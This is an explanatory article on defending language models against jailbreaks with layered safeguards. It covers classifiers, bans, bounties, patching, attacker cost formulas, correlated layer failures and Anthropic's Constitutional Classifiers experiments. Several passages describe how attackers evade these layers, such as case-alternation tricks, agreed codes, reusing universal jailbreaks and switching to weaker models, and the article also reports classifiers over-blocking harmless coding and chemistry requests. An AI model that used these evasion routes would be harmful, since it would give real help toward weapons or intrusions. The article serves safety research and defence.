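# Raising the cost of jailbreaking AI models with layered safeguards

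## From preventing every jailbreak to making jailbreaks expensive

Companies that sell access to large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train those models to refuse certain requests, such as asking for instructions for making a chemical weapon or code for breaking into a bank's computers. The training works against most users, but it has never worked against all of them, because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a forbidden request so that the model answers it anyway.

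OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, no longer wait to train this weakness away before releasing a model. They expect somebody to jailbreak it, and they add other protections, including separate programs that screen questions and answers, reviews of suspicious accounts, rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks, and quick fixes for reported jailbreaks. Engineers call this defence in depth, or layered safeguards. The aim is that attackers should need a lot of time, money and skill to get useful answers, and that any trick that works should soon stop working.

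### Jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and worst-case robustness

Suppose a developer forbids its cooking assistant to help anyone make mustard. A user types her question in alternating capital and small letters, an old trick that Anthropic mentions in its blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), and the assistant gives her a recipe. This is a jailbreak, but so far a narrow one. If the same way of typing also gets her advice on grinding the seeds, bottling the paste and running a mustard factory, it is a universal jailbreak. The assistant would have worst-case robustness only if no message, whatever its language or length, could get it to help with mustard.

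*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that post, defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably gets past the safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. This excludes techniques that work only one time in ten and those that draw out only what an encyclopedia would contain.

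Worst-case robustness means that a model resists every possible input, so a single successful jailbreak disproves it. No number of failed attempts can prove it, because there are too many possible inputs to test. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 pieces of text, there are 10^500 possible messages that are only 100 pieces long.

### Why developers stopped waiting

More than ten years ago, researchers found that small, deliberate changes to a picture could make an image-recognition model mislabel it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a long review of safety methods, describes the problem as largely unsolved after a decade of work. Text is harder to work with because a researcher can adjust an image's pixels gradually in the direction that fools the model, but can't change words by such small amounts. Citing the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, the review says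 this makes it unclear how anyone would even check that a model had become robust to text attacks.

The record for language models so far is no better. *Position* (2025) argues that the field is making no progress, that researchers moved on to language models without having solved the "toy" problems, and that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports successful attacks on all 12 of the recent defences it covers, which range from simple prompting to elaborate retraining. Some of them address a related problem, prompt injection, in which a third party tries to turn the model against its user. The paper is strong evidence that a new defence that looks perfect in its inventors' tests probably isn't, but weaker evidence about several defences stacked together, since it takes the 12 one by one.

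On 30 June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. This conclusion was convenient for the company, which was bringing back its model Claude Fable 5 after one reported jailbreak had led to its suspension. But Anthropic had said the same when it launched the model, and the outside literature points the same way. This evidence justifies "probably" but does not amount to a proof.

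OpenAI made a similar concession in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the models' release on 9 July. It says of universal jailbreaks that "it is likely that some such jailbreaks will exist for any model". The stated goal is to make finding one take considerable time and effort. This goes further than Anthropic's sentence because it concedes the dangerous kind of jailbreak, not only jailbreaks in general. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had written in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that "No single safeguard is sufficient against determined or adaptive misuse."

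### One request, followed through the layers

Someone with no chemistry training might use a jailbreak to ask a chatbot how to purify a restricted chemical. Anthropic and OpenAI arrange their safeguards somewhat differently, but the request would face roughly the same series of obstacles at either company.

Refusal training builds protection into the model itself. Developers train the model on many examples of requests it should decline, including disguised ones, until it habitually declines them. The model can use the whole conversation to decide, which some of the other layers can't, but it can miss disguises unlike any in its training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models, refused 59%. The gain is large,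 but it was measured on OpenAI's own tests and is weaker evidence of how the model would handle jailbreaks nobody has thought of yet.

Anthropic seems to place little value on this layer alone and to treat the classifiers as the barrier that matters. When someone using the name Pliny the Liberator published screenshots as evidence of a jailbreak of Fable 5, the company told SecurityWeek that they did not show one. It said a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon, whereas coaxing a model to continue after it has refused is a well-known limitation.

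An input classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads a request and blocks it if it looks harmful. Because it has only one task, its developer can train it intensively for that. Anthropic does so with artificial examples written from a list of allowed and forbidden topics. The classifier judges only the request, so it lets through a question that looks innocent even if the answer turns out to be harmful.

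An output classifier covers that case by checking the answer as the model writes it. The one Sharma and colleagues built gives a new verdict after every word or part of a word, so it can stop an answer partway through. But an output classifier doesn't see the user's question, so if the user and model have agreed on a code, the answer may look like nonsense or small talk. One remedy, which Sharma and colleagues used, is to train the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code. The other is an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

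OpenAI's version for GPT-5.6 mixes these types. A fast classifier flags conversations that touch on biology or hacking, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the content is allowed. For Sol and the mid-priced Terra, another classifier monitors the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing an answer, and can pause the text while a second check runs. On a test set that OpenAI filled with hard and borderline cases, the two-stage system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

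If a request gets past all of this and the user receives an answer, the remaining layers work afterwards. Reviewers and software search the logs for patterns that no single message reveals, such as the same person returning thirty times with slightly different questions about one process. Log review covers more activity than any other layer, but it happens too late to take back an answer.

OpenAI says it can act on a user's account through extra monitoring, stricter blocking, loss of access to the most sensitive capabilities, suspension or a ban. It also trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behaviour for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to OpenAI's safety overview of that model. These measures apply to accounts, so someone with a second account can try again. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool", since a security professional's questions can look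 just like a burglar's.

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report jailbreaks that no system notices. Anthropic takes reports on Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with freelance security researchers. But a bounty only brings in the jailbreaks that people choose to report, and a criminal with a working jailbreak has little reason to report it, since the company would then block it.

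In the last step, engineers reproduce the reported jailbreak, retrain a classifier on it and variants of it, and deploy the new version as a patch. *Rapid Response* (2024) gives early evidence that a few observed examples can be enough to block related attacks too, with a modest rise in refusals of harmless questions. Anthropic says its new classifier stops the specific technique behind the Fable 5 suspension in over 99% of cases. But a patch covers only jailbreaks that somebody has found and close variants of them.

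Sharma and colleagues compare layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an attack gets through only where the holes line up. Layering therefore helps only if the safeguards have different weaknesses. OpenAI says it trains refusals for biology separately from its classifiers so that a request that gets past one is less likely to get past the other.

### From "does an attack exist?" to "what does it cost?"

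Developers used to ask whether any attack could succeed against a safeguard, and after a decade they could expect the answer to be yes. With layered safeguards, they ask instead how much effort an attacker needs to find a jailbreak, use it for something, and keep it working. Classifiers mostly make a jailbreak harder to find. Log review and bans make it harder to use for weeks, and bounties and patches shorten the time it works.

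Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for hacking jailbreaks on the same principle. The draft scale grades a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can get it. A jailbreak earns no points just for existing. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would rank as severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

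How much effort a jailbreak takes is a more useful question than whether one is possible, but a harder one to answer. A successful attack gives an upper limit, because the jailbreak needs no more time than that team spent. A failed attack gives no firm lower limit, since the next attacker may be more skilled or luckier. The upper limits are sometimes low. In every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks, often within hours. Its testers had information about the safeguards that real attackers would not have, so an outsider would probably need longer, though nobody knows how much longer.

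### Why universal jailbreaks are the main target

Making a weapon takes many steps, each of which can go wrong in its own ways, so one forbidden answer is nearly useless to someone without training. Sharma and colleagues set out three conditions for a model to give such a person real help. Its answers must be reliable, because a novice can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. They must also cover nearly all the questions that come up along the way and be detailed enough to act on. A universal jailbreak meets all three conditions and, in the paper's words, converts the model into a variant "without any safeguards". Xander Davies, whose team tests the safeguards of most leading developers, makes the same distinction in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, between a model that says something toxic once and a recipe for getting accurate, harmful information every time.

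OpenAI makes a similar argument about hacking. Serious help with an intrusion takes dozens to hundreds of turns with the model, and if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the company argues, the quality of the work drops and the attacker's cost rises "exponentially". The effort of finding separate jailbreaks actually rises roughly in proportion to their number, but the chance of an uninterrupted run falls exponentially. An attacker who gets past the safeguards on nine turns out of ten has about a 0.5% chance of getting through fifty in a row, if the turns are independent. A universal jailbreak mostly removes this obstacle because the attacker can find it once and reuse it. It also need not make the model worse at the work. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of hacking exercises, under the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search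 had found, and 83.6% without it.

The argument is strongest for novices with long projects. An expert who is stuck on one step may need only one good answer, which a narrow jailbreak could supply. In hacking, a single output can be dangerous. Under Anthropic's draft scale, evaluators may raise the grade of a narrow or unreliable jailbreak if, for example, it has revealed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. A developer that looked only for universal jailbreaks would miss such cases.

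### What ordinary users pay

Every classifier lets some harmful requests through and blocks some harmless ones, which are called false positives. Its developer sets the threshold for blocking, and a setting that reduces one kind of mistake increases the other. Retraining can reduce both, but at any given time the developer's choice of threshold affects whether the errors fall more on users whose harmless requests are blocked or on people harmed by the requests that get through.

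Anthropic openly sets Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably innocent. It calls these requests a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for this model than ever before. Many jailbreaks therefore only get through requests within the margin, which are nearly harmless anyway. The margin also inconveniences programmers. After the June patch, the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the requests it blocked. Fortune (2026) quoted Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had joined Anthropic weeks earlier, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" at launch.

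OpenAI made a similar choice for hacking. Its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones did, and users who run into them can retry on a less capable model. In biology, OpenAI loosened the refusal training. In a test of advanced biology work, GPT-5.5 wrongly refused about 8% of harmless requests and Sol about 1%. On the most dangerous biology requests, the share of safe responses fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. OpenAI measured both figures without the classifiers, which are still in place to catch some of what the looser training lets through.

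## Theory: what an attack costs and what extra layers add

The idea of judging a safeguard by the effort an attacker needs to get past it is much older than language models. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a paper on protecting information in computer systems that discussed the "work factor", a principle borrowed from physical security. It compares the effort needed to get around a protection with the resources of the likely attacker. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. That is a lot for someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them all in under half a second.

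Saltzer and Schroeder warned that the principle fits computers only imperfectly. Anyone can calculate how long it takes to try every password, but an intruder can't get past many other protections by trying every possibility. The intruder has to wait for the hardware to fail or find a programmer's mistake, and it is very hard to estimate how long that will take. Looking for a jailbreak is the same kind of search, so a developer can't calculate in advance how much effort it will take and has to estimate it by watching people try.

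### Finding, using and replacing a jailbreak

An attacker pays to find a jailbreak, pays a little more each time she uses it, and pays again to replace whatever the developer takes away. A simple sum puts these together:

$$C = F + nU + kS + bL$$

- $C$ is the total cost to the attacker, in hours of work, with any money she spends converted into hours.
- $F$ is the cost of finding or buying the first jailbreak.
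- $n$ is the number of forbidden answers her project needs.
- $U$ is the cost of getting one answer with a working jailbreak, including failed tries.
- $k$ is the number of times the developer patches the jailbreak while she still needs it.
- $S$ is the cost of finding a substitute after a patch, which is usually less than $F$ because she has learned something from the first search.
- $b$ is the number of times the developer bans her.
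- $L$ is the cost of a new account, including getting past any identity check.

Suppose she spends 40 hours finding a universal jailbreak and half an hour on each of 50 answers. The developer patches it twice, each substitute takes 10 hours, and she loses five accounts that take an hour each to replace. The total is 40 + 25 + 20 + 5 = 90 hours. If she could find only narrow jailbreaks, at four hours each, the same 50 answers would take 200 hours before any patches or bans, and the next 50 would take 200 more. (These numbers are invented.)

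Two of the grades in Anthropic's draft severity scale correspond roughly to $F$ and $U$. A jailbreak that anyone can read about online gets the top score for ease of obtaining it, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero. The grade for effort is based on an attacker who already has the jailbreak, so it leaves out the work of finding it, which the first grade already covers.

Most research on jailbreaks reports only the attack success rate, which leaves out all these costs. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that this rate counts a jailbreak that works on the first query the same as one that uses up the whole budget. The paper's alternative lowers the score of each success for every extra step it took. But at the setting used in the paper's experiments, even the slowest success scores 0.8 out of 1, so the adjusted rate still mostly measures whether attacks work. It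 also counts only queries to the model, which are cheap, and leaves out human hours and lost accounts.

### Two layers with overlapping mistakes

Suppose a developer has an input classifier and an output classifier, and each misses 5% of jailbreak attempts. If their errors are independent, 5% of 5% of attempts get past both, which is 0.25%, or one in 400. This multiplication makes stacking safeguards look attractive.

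Real layers may miss some of the same attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact share that gets past both:

$$p_{12} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of attempts that each layer misses, and $p_{12}$ is the share that both miss. The standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ measure how much each layer's results vary from one attempt to the next. The correlation $\rho$ (rho) is 0 if the layers' mistakes are independent and 1 if both layers miss exactly the same attempts. With two miss rates of 5% and a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.0475 = 0.012, or 1.2%, which is nearly five times the 0.25% expected with independent mistakes. The second layer is still worth having, since 5% would get through without it, but it misses 24% of the attempts that get past the first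 layer, compared with 5% if its mistakes were independent.

Correlation also reduces the benefit of improving the layers. If the developer halves both miss rates to 2.5%, independent layers let through a quarter of what they did before. With the correlation still at 0.2, the share that gets through falls only to a little under half, from 1.2% to about 0.55%.

Software engineers met the same problem when they wrote several versions of one program so that if one failed, the others could cover for it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that the extra versions make a system more reliable, but that the assumption of independent failures is untenable. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that one jailbreak attempt in ten is unusually well disguised, and that each of two layers misses 32% of these and 2% of the rest, or 5% overall.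 Even if the layers have no particular flaw in common and make their mistakes independently within each group, together they let through about 1.1% of attempts.

Attackers, unlike accidents, seek out the hard cases. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, extended the work on software to security, where, as Alotaibi and Ahmed put it, the common cause of failure is an adversary. An attacker who finds a weakness that several layers share may beat them all with the effort of beating one. Safeguards around a language model are likely to share some weaknesses because they all surround the same model, and Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the layers in their test system weren't independent.

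Two layers' misses can overlap completely even when the correlation between them is well below 1. If one layer misses 5% of attempts and the other misses 20%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.46, and at that point the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one lets through. The formula also describes layers that judge the same message side by side, whereas deployed layers usually run one after another, and some change the message before the next one reads it.

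Testing each layer separately doesn't supply the numbers for the formula either. Red teamers who attack a filter for strange wording will find different messages from those who attack a classifier that checks meaning. Even if both teams get the same forbidden answer, a message that passes the filter may fail against the classifier. An attacker needs a single message that passes every layer, and such messages may be much rarer than the separate results suggest. The separate results can also make the system look safer than it is. Measuring how well the system resists attack requires testing all the layers together.

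### Repeated attempts and banned accounts

An attacker can also try again. If each attempt has a 0.25% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9975^1000, or about 92%. If failed attempts go unpunished, two good layers only slow the attacker down.

Now suppose the developer bans an account after 20 attempts. Each account then has a chance of about 5% of succeeding before it is lost, so she needs about 20 accounts on average. The correlation between the layers changes this number a great deal:

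| Correlation between two layers that each miss 5% | Attempts that get through | Average attempts needed | Chance that one account succeeds within 20 attempts | Average accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 83 | 21% | 5 |
| 1 | 5% | 20 | 64% | 1.6 |

Bans add the effort of getting a new account, $L$ in the cost formula, to every 20 attempts, but they don't change the number of attempts she needs. If a new account takes two minutes and an email address, 20 accounts take her 40 minutes. If each account requires a new identity document, most people would give up.

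Twenty accounts also get her only one success. If each of 50 answers needs a separate success, she will use about a thousand accounts. But if the first success is a universal jailbreak, she can reuse it and won't need most of those accounts.

A fixed limit on blocked messages would also catch innocent users. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, a programmer who sends 2,000 of them will have had about 20 flagged. Developers therefore need more than a count of blocked messages to distinguish her from an attacker.

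The figures of 92% and 20 accounts are right only if every attempt has the same chance of success, the attempts are independent, and the safeguards don't change. Every failure must also count towards a ban, and the developer must not recognise banned users who return.

An attacker who learns from each block becomes more likely to succeed with each attempt, so her attempts aren't independent, and she keeps what she has learned when her account is banned. Suppose that each refusal raises the chance of success on the next attempt by 1% of its current value, from 0.25% to 0.2525% and so on. Half of such attackers would succeed within about 130 attempts, or seven accounts, compared with about 280 attempts, or fourteen accounts, for attackers who learn nothing.

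The assumptions also fail in ways that help the developer. An attacker who keeps rewording one idea the classifiers already recognise may do no better with a thousand attempts than with one. The developer can use logs of blocked attempts to retrain the classifiers. If the developer can link a new account to a banned one, the attacker gets far fewer than 20 attempts from the new account.

### From red-teaming hours to an estimate of risk

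If a developer finds that skilled testers need 40 hours to get past its safeguards, it still has to decide whether 40 hours is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could decide this.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* follows the UK Ministry of Defence in defining a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The easiest safety case for a language model is that it lacks the ability to give dangerous help. Clymer and colleagues consider a model that has this ability, so their argument has to rest on its safeguards.

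The analysis starts with a novice attacker who has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that its assistant increases the expected harm from such attackers by less than a set amount.

Experts on the threat write a list of harmful requests that cover the steps an attacker would have to take. A red team tries to get the assistant to answer them, and a grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each tester's results give a curve of requests answered against hours spent. Testers can take the requests in any order and start with the easiest, which a real attacker often can't do, so the curves should make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

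Bans would interrupt the testing, so the developer measures the delay they cause separately. During the main test it bans nobody, but tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds hours to their totals. A different team finds out how many hours to add by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure to account for illegal methods that the team can't use.

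The hypothetical developer patches its safeguards by retraining them every 24 hours, but a tester who finds a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests in an afternoon. The experts judge that a real novice could use at most three answers a day, because she also has laboratory or other work to do. So in the test, the developer also patches after every three successful requests.

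It then combines the curves into one estimate of how long it takes to evade the safeguards for any number of requests, and puts this into a model of risk:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

$R$ is the expected harm per year, $a$ is the expected number of attempts per year, and $D$ is the expected damage from a successful attack. $f(t)$ describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success for an attacker who spends time $t$. The integral averages the chance of success over patient and impatient attackers.

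The developer calculates $R$ without its assistant, with an unprotected version of it, and with the protected version. Only $p(t)$ changes. Experts estimate it for the first two cases, partly from tests of what the model can do, and the red team's results give it for the third:

$$p_{\text{protected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unprotected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the number of requests the attacker has had answered, $Q$ is the number she makes per day when nothing blocks her, and $E(r)$ is the total time she loses to evading the safeguards. She gets as far as she would with an unprotected model, but later. The risk the developer is responsible for is $R$ with the protected assistant minus $R$ without any assistant.

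In an example with invented numbers, a novice needs 100 answers and makes five requests a day, so she would need 20 days with an unprotected model. The red team's results suggest that evading the safeguards would add 40 days, for a total of 60. Suppose ten people try each year, and 30% of them would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 60. If one in ten of those who finish succeeds, the unprotected model leads to 0.3 successes a year and the protected one to 0.05. If 0.02 successes a year would happen without the assistant, the safeguards cut its contribution from 0.28 to 0.03. Multiplying by $D$ gives the expected harm.

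The developer repeats the estimate after release, because far more people will then be looking for jailbreaks. If the estimate is heading above the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. In their example, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices who had already started needed time to finish.

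The three-month figure depends on the example's settings and is weak evidence about any real model. The authors call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs and admit that some of its assumptions are false, but they think a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. They also say that the method suits slow projects and is hard to apply where a few requests can cause serious harm, as with some hacking.

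The model assumes that the number of attempts per year stays fixed, which is doubtful. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) points out that attackers may try a method more often if AI makes it more likely to succeed. If so, good safeguards reduce harm more than the model predicts, because they also discourage people from trying. But a well-known jailbreak would also do more damage than predicted, since Clymer and colleagues assume that its release doesn't change how many people try.

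Most of the uncertainty comes from the experts' estimates of $a$, $D$ and $f(t)$, for which there are hardly any data. A developer can measure $E(r)$ much better than the other inputs. The model is therefore more convincing for comparing two sets of safeguards, where the same guesses apply to both, than for showing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Where the cost argument is weakest

Making jailbreaks more expensive doesn't stop an attacker who is willing to spend more. A government with a weapons programme, for example, can employ people to look for jailbreaks all year. Clymer and colleagues don't claim that their method would stop such an attacker, and a developer who used it would need a separate argument that its model gives the attacker little extra help.

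For everyone else, success becomes less likely as an attack takes more effort. In the invented example above, 40 extra days removed about five sixths of the successes without stopping the most patient attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a 2026 economic model of AI systems that anyone can download, makes a similar point about protections that skilled users can remove. These may still deter some opportunists, but they also get in the way of defensive work. Whether they are worth having depends on which effect is larger, and in the model it could be either.

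Sharing is a more serious problem, because one skilled person can do the difficult work for thousands of others. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, $F$ falls almost to zero for anybody who can copy and paste, and the hours a red team spent finding its own jailbreak no longer measure the effort an attacker needs.

Developers can also read published jailbreaks. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, expects exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because companies patch the ones in wide circulation. But FAR.AI also reports in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) that the underlying mechanism often survives and that attackers can adapt it. Publication therefore helps novices for less time than it helps people who know how to adapt a jailbreak.

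How much a novice gains from a jailbreak before it is patched depends on how quickly she asks her questions. At three answers a day, a jailbreak that lasts one day gives her three of the 100 answers she needs, and one that lasts a month gives her 90. But if she expects a patch tomorrow, she has good reason to ask all her questions tonight. Although she can't ask about problems she hasn't run into yet, and a sudden burst of such questions might stand out in the logs, assuming a limit of three a day still seems too optimistic for the defender when a jailbreak has been published.

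Private sales are harder to deal with because the developer may never see the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer pay bounties and also buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price drops to what a novice might pay. This would keep cheap jailbreaks out of novices' hands but would also reward the people who produce them.

An attacker can also switch to a less protected model. Timm and colleagues warn that people stopped by one company's safeguards could "shop around", and they found that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold. The attacker's cost is therefore the lowest cost of breaking any model that is good enough for her project. Safeguards on the best-protected model help only to the extent that the alternatives are worse.

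That advantage is often still large, since the most capable models tend to be the ones developers worry about. But it shrinks each time a poorly protected model catches up in capability, just as the Log4Shell jailbreak in Anthropic's example lost its value once every scanner could find the flaw.

Other companies' models can also make a developer's safety case misleading. To estimate the risk that a developer's assistant adds, Clymer and colleagues subtract the risk that would exist without it, including the risk from other companies' models. As those models improve, the subtracted risk grows and the assistant's contribution looks smaller, so the safety case becomes easier to pass even as the world becomes more dangerous. Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard that would require companies to block a set of common, easily found jailbreaks on all frontier models. This would make attackers'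 easiest option harder, which a single company can't do by improving its own safeguards.

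## Experiments on classifiers that screen requests and answers

The formula for two layers requires an estimate of how often each layer misses an attack. Some of the most detailed published figures come from Anthropic, which has described two generations of the classifiers that guard Claude. Sharma and colleagues presented the original system in January 2025. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described its replacement, and the paper then appeared in the proceedings of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Anthropic tested its own product in both papers.

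### From a written list to training examples

A classifier learns from labelled examples, but a company can't easily collect thousands of real requests for help with chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write the examples instead.

They began with a document they call a constitution, which lists in ordinary English what to block and what to allow. The chemical-weapons version blocks help with acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's list of the most dangerous agents, and with getting round the controls on buying them. The much longer list of permitted topics includes school chemistry, soap, fireworks, batteries and food preservation. It also includes forging an identity card and hacking a hospital, which are harmful but unrelated to chemical weapons, so the classifier learns to ignore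 them and leaves them to Claude's own refusals.

Adding examples written from the permitted list made the classifiers over 40% better at resisting jailbreaks. A classifier that can't distinguish text about soap from text about nerve gas gives both a high score. Its developer then has to set a high threshold to avoid blocking the text about soap, which lets more of the text about nerve gas through.

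Next, they used a "helpful-only" model, which its developer had not trained to refuse requests, to write questions on the topics in both lists and then answer them. Another model removed any refusals, because mislabelling them as harmful answers would mistrain the classifier.

The researchers then used augmentation, which creates more examples by changing their form but not their meaning. They translated the examples, paraphrased them, varied the standing instructions that come before a conversation, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combined several of these changes. To illustrate with invented numbers, one question in five languages, with four paraphrases in each and ten jailbreak styles for each paraphrase, would give 200 examples. This should teach the classifier to recognise the subject whatever form it takes. They completed the training set with harmless text from outside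 contractors.

For an early prototype, the team also had a model invent new attacks. They left this material out of the improved version because the harmless conversations generated alongside the attacks were so close to the forbidden topics that they blurred the line between harmless and forbidden content. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of disguise all improved detection.

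### How each classifier reaches a verdict

The input classifier is a small language model. Software inserts the whole conversation into a fixed question about whether any of it seeks or provides help with chemical weapons, and the classifier predicts the next word of the reply. The score rises with the probability of the verdict "harmful", and a score above the threshold blocks the request. The question also treats any attempt to set up a secret code as harmful, whatever the hidden message contains, so the classifier should block even a request from a parent who teaches Claude a code for a treasure hunt.

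After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. During training, that estimate is

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{s\le t}\sigma(z_s)$$

where $z_t$ is the classifier's raw score after token $t$ and $\sigma$ converts any score into a probability between 0 and 1. The training compares each $p_t$ with the correct label for the whole answer, which rewards the classifier for recognising a harmful answer early.

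The setting $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. At the start, $p_t$ is the probability at each token alone, which keeps training stable. By the end, $p_t$ is the highest probability so far, which matches how the system behaves in use. For example, if the probabilities after four successive words are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the running maximum is 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.8, the system stops the answer at the third word, so the later drop to 0.3 has no effect.

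Sharma and colleagues found that scoring text token by token was less accurate than predicting the next word of a verdict, for both the input and output classifiers. They still used token-by-token scoring for the output classifier because it simplified showing users an answer as the model writes it.

Stopping an answer partway helps only if the harmful part hasn't appeared yet. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts. For the attempts that only the output classifier caught, the team cut each answer where the classifier would have stopped it and had a model check the text the user would already have read. In 117 cases, about 1.2% of all attempts, that partial answer was already harmful.

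### The automated test and how it counted success

In their main automated test, Sharma and colleagues generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and sent them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model of late 2024, with and without classifiers. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

All the prompts were attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. The team built them by combining published jailbreaks, tricks that Anthropic's own testers had found, and changes to the text such as translation. They then discarded every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer even from the helpful-only model. Because the test set contains only prompts that work on that model, the starting success rate of 86% is far higher than an ordinary attacker would achieve.

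To decide whether an answer was harmful, they sampled five answers to each question from the helpful-only model, had a language model list the key points in each, and merged the lists into a marking scheme, or rubric. If a helpful-only answer covers $\alpha$ of the rubric's topics on average, a jailbroken answer had to cover at least

$$\max\left(2,\ \lceil \alpha/4 \rceil\right)$$

topics, where the brackets mean rounding up. Most helpful-only answers cover about two-thirds of their rubric. For a rubric with 12 topics, $\alpha$ would be about 8, and a jailbroken answer would need only two topics to count.

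Before grading, a model turned any coded answer back into plain English, so that an attacker couldn't evade the rubric by asking for an answer in cipher. A separate check removed refusals, and a last model confirmed that the answer addressed the original question. Two topics out of eight is a low threshold, so the 4.4% includes answers that would have helped a novice very little. Sharma and colleagues report that rubrics sometimes fail to distinguish general knowledge from usable instructions.

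The team also checked the results for universal jailbreaks and found that no single disguise got answers to all ten questions. This is encouraging but limited, because an attacker could use different disguises for different questions.

A smaller comparison tested how much each layer contributed, using a random tenth of the prompts that human red teamers had written against the prototype. The helpful-only model gave harmful answers to about 16% of these prompts, and Claude with its refusal training to about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier stopped roughly three-quarters of the remainder, leaving 0.5%. The starting rate is low, probably because many testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the safeguards and so got answers to different questions.

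### Refusals and compute in the original system

The classifiers raised the share of ordinary conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues measured this on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the rise amounts to 19 conversations. According to Anthropic's blog post, the difference wasn't statistically significant, so chance alone could have produced it.

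The classifiers block harmless chemistry conversations more often than average. In a sample of 1,000 such conversations, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. They blocked 26% of the very hard chemistry questions in a set called GPQA, compared with 1.5% of easier exam questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so the team expects the problem to shrink as models improve.

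The 0.38 figure also covers chemical weapons only. Applied to a broader list that included other weapons, the same improved method would have wrongly refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, over four times as much. The far stricter prototype that human red teamers attacked refused about 44% of traffic, too much for a commercial product.

Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within certain limits, such as a rise of at most 0.5 percentage points in refusals of harmless multi-turn chats. They chose it using their jailbreak dataset, so the same thresholds would probably do slightly worse than 4.4% on new attacks.

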